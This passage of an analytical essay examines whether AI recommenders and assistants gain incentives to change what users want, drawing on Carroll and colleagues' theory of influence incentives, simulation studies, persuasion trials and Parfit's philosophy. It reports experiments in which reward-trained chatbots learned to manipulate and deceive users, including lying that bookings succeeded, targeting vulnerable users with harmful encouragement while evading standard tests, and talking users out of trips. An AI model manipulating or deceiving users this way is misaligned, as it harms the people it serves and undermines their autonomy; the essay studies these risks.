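Letting people judge each moment as they live through it seems natural. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks do something similar, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Real-time reward would also count Mira's disappointment only while she felt it, and counting it that way widened the gap between editing and helping to 14.6. A designer could instead let an earlier or later version of the person do the rating, but those alternatives also have problems.

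### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, Bob starts in a natural cognitive state. At each step, an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being left alone at −100 and seeing the theories at 100.

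Under real-time reward, the first exposure scores −100 because Bob is still in his natural state when it happens. He is a conspiracy theorist by the time he rates the later exposures, so each of those scores 100.

| Steps | Total for always doing nothing | Total for always influencing him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Compared with leaving Bob alone, the system loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later step, so it is 20 points behind after two steps and 70 ahead after three. If it plans for three or more steps, the best policy is to start converting him immediately and never stop.

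A defender of real-time reward could say that Bob is better off if conspiracy theories give him so much satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes both that we can add up satisfaction over time and that 100 points from converted Bob mean the same as 100 points from natural Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

The defender could instead say that natural Bob should have given the first exposure a much lower rating. He would have to rate it below −800 to make the system leave him alone for ten steps, and below −8,900 for a hundred steps. But if natural Bob may adjust his ratings to get the result he wants, so may converted Bob, and each can always respond to the other with a more extreme rating.

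In a simpler example from the same paper, the person would rather be left alone than influenced, whether she is in her ordinary state or an altered one. In her ordinary state, she rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In her altered state, she rates them at 25 and 20. Because both ratings are 20 points higher in the altered state, the system influences her at every step except the last, to put her in that state and keep her there. Over two steps, this scores 0 + 25 = 25, compared with 10 for leaving her alone.

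This is harder to defend than the conversion of Bob, because the person's earlier and later selves agree about what they want. By the same reasoning, an assistant could score higher by making Mira easier to please in general, even if she would object both before and after the change.

### When a long enough future makes influence pay

To say that a system has changed someone's preferences, we need a baseline, which is how those preferences would have developed without the system. In the model, the baseline is what happens to θ if the system always does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective makes the person's preferences develop differently from the baseline. This holds even when the change is a side effect, as when the assistant's best policy is to recommend good television and Mira's ambition fades as a result.

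Theorem 1 covers a class of cases in which real-time reward always creates such an incentive if the system plans far enough ahead. These cases have a finite number of states and actions, and nothing in them happens by chance. The person has only two cognitive states, the original and a changed one. One particular action, taken in a situation the system can reach, causes an irreversible change from the first to the second.

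Suppose that, over an endless future, some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the change than any policy could earn without it, by at least some fixed margin. Carroll and colleagues prove that every policy that is best under real-time reward will then change the person, provided the planning horizon (the number of steps over which the system adds up rewards) is long enough.

The proof works because the change takes a limited number of steps, so any loss from making it occurs only once, while the benefit grows with every later step. However strongly the person objects at the start, the benefit outweighs the objection over a long enough horizon. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, who recovers whenever the system leaves him alone, but his numbers follow the same pattern.

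Mira's do too, if a dulled ambition never comes back. Suppose the end of her conflict is worth 10 points in each of five years, while the novel, the costs and her objection still count once. Editing now scores 0.95 × 50 − 0.5 − w = 47 − w, and helping scores 0.4 × (50 + 12) − 3 = 21.8. Helping scores higher only if the weight of her objection, w, is more than 25.2, up from 3.2. Counting the objection every year would lower that threshold to about 5. But under real-time reward, the amount subtracted each year depends on Mira's feelings at the time, and after the editing she may no longer mind.

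The theorem describes the best possible policies, but it doesn't show whether a system would find them in training. Carroll and colleagues also assume the system has complete information about the person's reward functions and how they change, which no real system has. They think this assumption makes their conclusion stronger, because the difficulty remains even with that information.

### From changing rewards to meta-preferences

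Theorem 1 covers rewards that change for any reason, and applying it to meta-preferences takes a further step. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express preferences about influence only indirectly. Bob can give a low rating to the action of showing him conspiracy theories, but he can't use his reward function to rate the change from one cognitive state to another. They suggest adding such ratings in future work.

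Mira's wish to stop feeling torn is about her own state of mind, so it must be translated to fit the model. One way is to assume she rates every evening a little lower while she feels torn. Real-time reward then favours anything that ends the conflict, including the loss of her ambition. This translation seems fair, but it is an application of the model, not part of what Carroll and colleagues proved.

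Meta-preferences can also remove the initial penalty that made influencing Bob score lower than leaving him alone over one or two steps. Suppose he had wished to be more open-minded, and the system counted conspiracy theories as fulfilling that wish. His first exposure might then score 20 instead of −100. Leaving him alone scores 10, so influencing him would score higher from the first step. A person who asks for a change in herself may, without meaning to, greatly reduce the penalty for changing her in a way she didn't intend.

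An influence incentive isn't always bad. If the assistant truthfully tells Mira how few first novels find a publisher and she loses interest, θ has changed, but she may just have learned something. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a change of belief should generally count as a change in reward, but they expect the two to be very hard to separate in practice. They also show that the exact numbers from Bob's case fit an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired woman to exercise, which she is glad of once she has more energy. Many people would welcome the trainer but object to what happened to Bob, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable.

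### Why changing the planning horizon is not enough

Theorem 1 needs a long planning horizon, so an obvious remedy is to shorten it, which prevents some kinds of influence. A system that plans one message ahead can't learn to wear down Mira's ambition over ten conversations. A system that plans one or two steps ahead wouldn't convert Bob, because the gains within that horizon wouldn't make up for the loss from the first exposure.

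But some influence raises a system's reward immediately. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender system can show a user either news or clickbait. The user rates clickbait highly at first, then becomes disillusioned and gives lower ratings to whatever comes next. A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait because it doesn't account for the later drop in ratings, while one that plans further ahead mostly avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon might also let a system discover how to make its users addicted, which takes too many steps for a system with a short horizon to learn.

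The same influence can also become the best policy as the horizon grows, then stop being the best as it grows further. Carroll and colleagues construct a case where leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing her loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points at the third and 1 fewer at each step after that. With a horizon of one step, the system can't change her. With two to five steps it can, but it would score less than by leaving her alone. Influence is the best policy from six to fifteen steps, but not from sixteen onwards. A designer who tested the system at horizons of five and twenty steps would find no incentive to influence her at either, and might wrongly conclude that ten was safe.

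It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it chose the video it predicted would lead to the most watching over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that planned the whole session. They add that on real platforms, users also change for other reasons and companies filter the recommendations, and that nobody has yet studied how much this weakens the effect.

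If Mira's assistant chose each message by predicting how settled she would be at the end of the month, its effective horizon could be a month. After enough retraining, it could learn to spend the month talking her out of her novel, even though it only ever picks the next message.

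## What experiments show about systems that shift what people want

The case that an AI might edit desires has so far rested on arithmetic and proofs. Testing it against evidence requires separating three claims: that a system has an incentive to influence people, that it is able to, and that its influence produces a lasting change in what they want, rather than in what they believe or briefly do. Simulations show that learning algorithms can find and act on the incentive. Trials with thousands of people show that chatbots can change opinions, at least for a while. There is much less evidence of lasting changes in desires.

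### Recommenders trained on simulated users

The early experiments used simulated users, whose preferences researchers can read directly and who can be polarised without harming anyone. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender to suggest 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and rewarded it for clicks. Each of the five simulated users started with a set chance of clicking on posts from each source. For the most left-wing user, the chance was 40 percent for left-wing posts and 10 percent for each of the other two kinds. The simulation also included a simplified rule, based on research into social media, that seeing posts from the other side makes a user keener on posts from their own.

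The recommender learned to exploit that rule. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of a session finding out what the user liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which the user seldom clicked, and in the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the user now clicked more often. Right-wing users got the reverse. As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, the recommender lost clicks early and then gained them repeatedly. Showing a right-wing post to the most left-wing user initially lost about 0.3 of a click. But if that user's chance of clicking left-wing posts rose to the simulation's ceiling of 75 percent, every later left-wing post would get 0.35 of a click more.

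The recommender didn't need to polarise users to score well. A crude rule scored about as well by recommending posts at random for the first ten, then sticking with whichever source had earned the most clicks. Repeated training runs still arrived at the polarising strategy. A company therefore can't rule out manipulation by its system just because manipulating users brings little extra benefit.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose preferences could point in any direction around a circle. Users chose less randomly when their preferences pointed in certain directions, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences toward those directions. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove the group's preferences to one spot. A recommender that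 optimized only for immediate engagement pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The researchers then scored users' choices against three sets of preferences: those users held at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
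|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender looks better if the users it has changed do the scoring. By the preferences they started with, its recommendations were worth about nothing. (Adding a penalty for such shifts to the objective greatly reduced them.)

Both experiments measured simulated preferences, and in both the researchers built in a way for the algorithm to change them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which the system would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings are like this. The results are therefore good evidence that an algorithm will shift preferences when doing so helps it meet its objective, but they don't show how often it would help on a real platform.

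### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Language models can influence people more flexibly, since they can say anything. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small Llama 3 model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave the chatbot's replies a thumbs up or down. After a few rounds of training on those ratings, the chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, agreed with extreme political views, and told users that failed bookings had gone through.

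When only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change.

Most of these results don't show desire editing. The simulated drug users already wanted drugs, and the chatbot earned approval by going along with them. The booking experiment comes closer. Williams and colleagues tried to fix the lying by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying, but it learned to steer users away from booking. In one example, it asks whether the user really wants to go to New York in this weather. It couldn't book the trip, so it discouraged users from wanting to go, much as Mira's assistant might when she gets stuck on her novel. The experiment measured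 what the chatbot said and how the simulated users rated it, so we don't know how a real traveller's wishes would have changed.

The theory of influence incentives suggests that longer planning could make some manipulation worse. Williams and colleagues tried planning horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, but training at that length was unstable, which they attribute to their optimiser.

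In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later tested a preference model of the kind that developers use to train commercial assistants. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, for instance by telling her what to value. They sampled 32 replies to each from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and picked the replies that the preference model scored highest. Picking from more candidates barely changed how often the chosen replies took over the user's judgement. Unlike the simulated user feedback, this preference model evidently doesn't reward manipulation, but it doesn't discourage it much either.

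### How far chatbots move opinions

Most trials with real people measure opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the most relevant to slow, quiet influence like that of Mira's assistant. The trial randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

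Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

This is reassuring, but I would be wary of applying it to Mira, because her assistant would get many more chances to influence her. An economic policy may come up rarely in eight weeks of ordinary chat, while someone writing a book with an assistant's help mentions the book all the time. The gap between 1 and 21 points may also shrink with time, because the open conversation came last and its effect was probably still fresh.

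Such effects fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The researchers also measured behaviour by asking 2,888 people how much of a £1 bonus they would give to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

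Earlier experiments covered a shorter period and found that effects faded more slowly. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), after a month about half of the effect on political views remained in Britain and a third in the United States.

There is little doubt that AI models can immediately change people's views. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did.

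Something roughly like Bob's conversion has also been seen in real people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbot could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and more collaborative than the other group did, and reported more trust in AI. Training on ratings like these would favour the chatbot that misled people. A later correction reversed the effect, but Bob had no such correction because his recommender never stopped. Instructing the model to be accurate also made it far less able to promote the theories.

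People also resist a chatbot more when they know it is meant to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on 60 British policy issues on which AI had previously been especially persuasive. Disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent weakened its effect on every issue by an estimated 2 points or more.

These experiments show that systems can change people's opinions and beliefs, and that the changes last for weeks in some cases. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to desires. For example, Mira could come to believe that few first novels find a publisher and still want to write one.

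### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Research on addiction separates liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a person can want something more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots can have this effect. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

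People found the warm versions more engaging at first, but the novelty wore off. On a 100-point scale, they rated the warm versions 11 points higher than the cold ones after the first conversation and only 4 points higher by the twentieth.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose faster over the month. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version were also nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later, so the effect seems to require repeated conversations.

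Individual participants varied widely around these averages. Liking and wanting the chatbot both rose for 45 percent of participants and both fell for 18 percent. Another 14 percent liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The other 23 percent came to want it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one produces one extra person in this last group. With warm versions and emotional conversations combined, the number is 11.

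This trial is the most direct evidence that a chatbot can change what people want, but its measures of sadness and intentions are self-reports. The rise in sadness also came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. To test behaviour, the researchers let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. Forty-four percent did, and people who had used it for a month were twice as likely to as people who had used it once. But on average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones. Because the researchers asked about future companionship as the month ended, we can't tell whether the new desire lasted.

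The desire was also for the chatbot itself. Companies have long known how to make people want more of a product, but making someone stop wanting to write is a different task. The researchers set the chatbot's warmth by hand, so it did not discover the strategy on its own.

A developer's training could still push in the same direction, because developers often train on ratings of single conversations, and first impressions overstated how much people would go on liking warm chatbots. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical 2025 models were already fairly close to the moderate warmth that produced the most attachment. The trial doesn't show whether the change was bad for participants. A month with a warm chatbot brought no measurable benefit to their mental health or social lives, but a person's sadness at a goodbye doesn't show whether they mind feeling that way.

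### Evidence from everyday use

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments, even though every political campaign has access to the technology. This should make us less confident that laboratory results apply to elections. The lack of evidence matters less for private assistants, because a change in one user's ambitions would leave no public trace.

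Sharma and colleagues studied private use by having Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations that people held with Claude during one week of December 2025. The models flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For value judgements, this meant users letting the AI make moral decisions for them, for instance by asking whether a partner was toxic and accepting the answer. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent.

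They also looked for signs of actual harm. About 0.048 percent of conversations showed a user adopting distorted beliefs, and 0.018 percent showed a user acting against their own values, typically by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. They found no case in which a user's value judgements had become distorted.

That zero is weak evidence because the classifiers analyzed one conversation at a time and depended largely on users expressing regret to the chatbot. They would miss someone like Mira after a successful edit, whose values had changed over months and who was content with the result.

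More worryingly, in a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average where the markers pointed to distorted actions or value judgements, which often meant that the user had expressed regret. Users seem to reward some influence they don't notice, but penalise it when they notice and regret it. The data are observational, and users may simply enjoy being told what to do. But they suggest that real users create a milder form of the incentive that Williams and colleagues built into their simulated users.

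The field evidence on recommenders covers a longer period but is harder to interpret. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, asked whether Amazon had made it harder for readers to change their tastes between 1998 and 2018. He used Barrier-to-Exit, a measure Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) introduced in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*. It estimates how much effort a user must make before a system registers a change in preference. For a reader who is losing interest in thrillers, the measure adds up her middling thriller ratings between a point of unusually high interest and a later point of unusually low interest. A higher total means the change took more effort.

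Among about 50,000 users, Barrier-to-Exit rose by 1.8 percent a year, or about 43 percent over the two decades, after adjusting for how many books people rated. Rystrøm takes this as evidence that these users had found it harder to change their preferences, but he says the evidence is not conclusive.

His caution seems right. The study measured only ratings, which are a small part of the data Amazon has on a customer, and it had no comparison group that bought books without recommendations. It also scored only readers who rated many books and then visibly changed their minds, about 0.1 percent of the people in the original data. This excluded any reader whom the recommendations had kept on thrillers for good. The trend could therefore understate the effect of the recommender, or have little to do with it.

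### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies tests the failure that Mira's case illustrates. A test would need a system that has information about a person's meta-preferences, is rewarded for satisfying them and can influence the desires they concern. Ashton and Franklin proposed that recommenders should learn meta-preferences, but their paper reports no trial. The literature searches behind this evidence found no experiment with such a system, although none was designed specifically to find one.

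A simulated version looks feasible with existing methods. Researchers could adapt the training set-up of Williams and colleagues by giving each simulated user two conflicting desires and a wish for the conflict to end, then rewarding the chatbot when the conflict ended. They could vary how hard each desire was to fulfil and see which one the chatbot encouraged. A trial with people would need lower stakes, informed consent and a comparison group without the assistant, since some ambitions fade anyway. It would also have to record at the start what participants wanted and which outcomes they would welcome, because asking only afterwards would miss people whose wishes had changed along with their desires.

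## Whose judgement of the change counts

If researchers asked people what they wanted before and after a trial, the two answers would sometimes conflict. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order fast food. The assistant can hold her to the first request or obey the second. In one version, the assistant has soothed away her worries about health, and Alice approves of this afterwards, though she would have been horrified beforehand.

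An objective has to specify which version of Alice judges the change. It could be Alice before the change, Alice after it, Alice as she would have become without the assistant, an idealised Alice, or all of them together. Carroll and colleagues write a formula for each option and test it on small invented cases, and every formula gives a bad answer in at least one of them.

### The person before

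Initial reward is the sum of the ratings that the person would give every step based on her preferences at the start. Under this measure, Alice's assistant keeps refusing the fast food, as she asked. It also seems to remove any reason for desire editing, because her initial preferences determine the ratings even if her desires later change.

A system can have a reason to change someone even when the change is judged by that person's initial preferences. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life. The original Derek rates that life highly, so the best policy by his initial reward is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him indefinitely. The assistant would then fulfil his original ambition by turning him into someone who rates each step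 of that life at −10.

This outcome is less obviously bad than the one with Bob and the conspiracy theories. Derek knew he might be unhappy, and plenty of people who hate writing are glad to be writers. The case is adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting to be one. He did stop, though he didn't come to think poetry was any less worthwhile. Parfit asks whether his old desire still gave him a strong reason to write poems, and expects most of us to find it hard to believe that it did.

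Parfit also discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, and expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Parfit argues that he cannot rationally give those future values equal weight if he now thinks them worthless. This argument supports the young man's judgement only while he holds his present values. Twenty years later, by the same reasoning, he should follow his middle-aged values and disregard his earlier ones. The argument therefore gives no lasting support to a designer who fixes the standard at the start.

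### The person after

Final reward adds up the ratings that the person would give every step if asked at the end. The argument for it is that people learn from experience, so Alice knows more about both ways of eating at the end than she did at the start.

Final reward gives the system an incentive to change Bob because the changed Bob does the rating. Leaving him alone scores 10 from the natural Bob, while converting him scores 100 from the conspiracy theorist he becomes. Converting him is therefore worthwhile even if the system plans only one step ahead, whereas under real-time reward it had to plan at least three. Final reward also leaves out the earlier Bob's objection, which was counted but outweighed under real-time reward.

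In Derek's case, the best policy by final reward is to keep him a poet until the last step and then let him stop. This is apparently because once he goes back to longing for the poet's life, he will look back on it with approval.

Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward, since people compare answers after reading them. By then, flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of something awkward may have won them over.

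Parfit sees no general reason to expect that people's values will change through wisdom rather than corruption. This weakens a defence that could be made of final reward, that people usually grow wiser. He remarks that many poets make worse and worse selections in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. He accepts that someone who believes he will grow wiser should give his future values extra weight, but adds that someone who can predict a particular change of mind, and already thinks the new view better justified, has in effect already changed his mind. There is even less reason to expect wisdom when a system picked the change because it would raise the score.

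### The person she would have become

Natural-shifts reward considers, for each step, all the cognitive states the person might have been in by then if the system had done nothing. It averages the ratings the person would give in those states, with more weight on the more probable ones. This allows for Alice changing her mind for reasons of her own, but the assistant can't raise its score by changing her mind so that she rates it more favourably.

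The trouble is that this judge has never experienced what the system does. The user who rates clickbait highly at first and later becomes disillusioned would have stayed keen on it if he had been shown only ordinary news. That version of him does the scoring, so the best policy under this objective is to serve him clickbait forever. The outcome is no better for Derek, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the assistant makes him a poet here too.

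With natural-shifts reward, the AI also doesn't help people change in ways they wouldn't have managed alone. Without her AI personal trainer, Diana, who is tired, would have stayed on the couch scrolling through her phone. Every nudge to exercise is rated by the preferences she would have had there, so the trainer leaves her on the couch. Alice presumably asked for help because she could see where her diet was heading without it.

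### An idealised version

With privileged reward, every step is rated from one chosen cognitive state, whether or not the person is ever in it. That state might be the one Alice would be in if she were calm, well informed and free of cravings. Carroll and colleagues place coherent extrapolated volition in this category. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in 2004, and it appeals to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The philosopher Roderick Firth had earlier described a similar "ideal observer", who would have to know and perceive everything. Designers can't consult such a judge, so they have to guess its answers.

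The designer must also choose the judge, and the ratings don't help with that choice. Bob's case and Diana's have exactly the same numbers. Most people would trust Bob as he was before the change, and many would trust Diana as she is after it. A formula that takes in only the ratings must treat the two alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. (Some people would say that Diana has every right to be left in peace, which would rescue the formula but not the trainer.)

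More information wouldn't necessarily make someone a sensible judge either. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to the same book, Parfit (1984) repeats John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. The man knows he could make great progress in a useful part of applied mathematics, but he still prefers the grass. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick dealt with such cases by requiring that a person's desires be in harmony with reason. A designer who imposed that requirement on Alice would be deciding what it is reasonable for her to eat.

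### All of them at once

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal uses the ratings the person would give in every cognitive state they could reach, so it doesn't have to choose one state as the judge. A policy is unambiguously desirable if, in each of these states, the person would rate the whole course of events at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is rated higher in one state without being rated lower in another.

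This can allow the assistant to act. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. After taking up either career, Taylor would prefer it to the other, but would still think, as now, that staying stuck is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. Carroll and colleagues leave open how to choose between the two.

Such agreement is rare, however. Below are the best policies by each objective for three of their cases.

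| Who does the scoring | Bob, before any conspiracy theories | Derek, who longs to be a poet | Diana, tired on the couch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her there |
| The person at the end | Convert him | Make him a poet, then let him stop at the last step | Nudge her |
| The person without the system | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her there |
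| One chosen version | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Every version | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her there |

Under the option in the last row, the assistant avoids every disaster by never doing anything, so Alice would probably get no help. The assistant could turn her into someone who enjoys fast food without guilt, and that version of Alice would veto the help the actual Alice asked for, because she would rather have no assistant than one that nags her about vegetables.

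The rule blocks an action if the person would object to it in any state they *could* reach, including states the system doesn't intend to produce. A more persuasive system can bring about more states in which the person might object, so the rule tends to become stricter as the system becomes more capable. That may be right for dangerous actions, but here it stops an assistant from helping Mira with her novel because the assistant could have talked her out of writing it.

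Carroll and colleagues suggest that if nothing passes the test, designers might ask whether to build the system at all. They also take some comfort in how people help each other acceptably without a theory of which of a person's selves to serve. But a friend who encourages Alice to eat well usually can't keep changing her desires until she agrees with him.

### Adding up desires or judging a whole life

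All five formulas add up ratings step by step. Parfit thought adding them was itself a mistake, and he used a case of addiction to show why.

Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. If you accept, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes painful if it goes unmet for an hour. You will have ample supplies for life, and the drug has no other effects. You would rather not become an addict, and afterwards you will always regret it, but only mildly, since the main inconvenience is having to carry the drug around.

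Parfit calls a theory **summative** if it measures how well someone's life goes by adding up her fulfilled desires and subtracting the unfulfilled ones, each according to its strength. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 5, your daily regret a strength of 1, and your initial objection a strength of 20. The addiction then adds a net 4 points a day, and by the sixth day the total outweighs your initial objection. A summative theory therefore implies that the person with the syringe has done you a favour. Parfit finds this implausible, and he seems right.

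Parfit uses another example to reject the obvious repair, which is to ignore any desire that the person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain strongly wants not to be in that state, but she would also prefer not to have this desire, because the state wouldn't hurt if she didn't dislike it. On the repaired theory, her desire wouldn't count, so the pain wouldn't be bad for her.

Reweighting, which gives less weight to desires that people disown, could make the same mistake. The smoker and the patient would both like a desire to go away, but the patient fully endorses her desire for pain relief. She wants it gone because she wants the pain gone. A system that recorded both wishes as disapproval would give less weight to relieving her pain.

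Parfit's preferred solution is to count only global preferences, which are about some part of one's life considered as a whole, or about one's whole life. You would prefer a life without the addiction, and you would still prefer it as an addict. The morning cravings don't count separately, since you took them into account when forming that preference. A value learner would then have to learn which course of life a person prefers instead of adding up her satisfaction hour by hour.

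Global preferences give a clear answer here because Parfit stipulates that the addict keeps regretting the addiction. If the drug also removed the regret, you would prefer a life without the drug before taking it and a life with it afterwards.

Parfit considers such reversals with a lower-stakes choice. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and whichever he chooses, he will be glad he chose it. He says that if he would be mildly glad about the party but very glad about the play, the play gives him the better evening. Comparing the strength of the two preferences is sensible when choosing how to spend an evening, but a system that can edit desires could exploit this test just by making the edited person very glad of the change.

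*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes an extreme case, in which a pill replaces a man's desires. By assumption, the pill leaves him better off on every general measure of subjective well-being, including the overall satisfaction of his preferences. His beliefs about his life are accurate. If subjective well-being is all that matters, and more of it over a lifetime is always better for him, taking the pill would be best for him.

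So a global preference blocks desire editing only as long as the editing doesn't change that preference too. It may be harder to change than a craving, because it covers so much of a person's life. Mira might lose her taste for an evening's writing fairly easily and still think that her life as a whole should include a book. But if her assistant is rewarded when she approves of her life, it has a reason to change that belief too.

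### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Cass Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden argued over nudges, which raise a milder form of the problem. A nudge, such as a reminder or default setting, steers people towards a choice without removing the alternatives. In their book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Sunstein proposed that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

Sunstein (2017) points out in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that in many cases it is straightforward whose judgement counts. Luke has heart disease and forgets his medication, and he is very glad of his doctor's text messages reminding him to take it. Ted cannot give up smoking until graphic warnings on the packets put him off. Both men welcome the help before and after they receive it.

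Other people have no settled preference until the nudge creates one. Mary prefers whichever health plan is her default, whether it is cheap with limited cover or expensive with wide cover. Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor can emphasise what he stands to lose by refusing it or by having it, and he will gladly follow the advice either way.

Sunstein accepts that the criterion can't decide which way to nudge Mary or Thomas. He thinks we have to inquire directly into their welfare or look at what informed, active choosers tend to select. But he argues that the criterion still rules out some nudges. For example, Gretchen likes the high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria. When the employer moves the salads to the front, she starts choosing salad and likes it a lot. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the criterion. Sunstein admits that it may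 not be entirely comforting if nudgers can meet the criterion by altering people's preferences, and he recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) replies that if Thomas's judgement depends on how someone frames the options, we can't use it to choose the frame. He also doubts that Thomas's approval is as firm as Sunstein assumes. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might look at a medical website that uses the opposite frame and wish he had decided differently.

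Sugden argues that Sunstein needs "latent" preferences to choose between Thomas's two judgements. These are the preferences a person would reveal if she had all the information and made no psychological errors, and Sugden sees no psychological basis for them. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* similarly objects that people often construct their preferences when they face a choice, and so have no stable ranking for a nudger to uncover.

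Sugden has the stronger argument, especially when applied to AI assistants. A doctor doesn't control what else Thomas reads, but an assistant that did could keep him from seeing the other website, and his approval would then look like a settled judgement. Sunstein's test also becomes easier to pass as the intervention becomes more powerful. A weak nudge might leave Gretchen complaining about her lettuce and so fail the test, while one that thoroughly changed her tastes would pass.

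### Changing the meta-preference first

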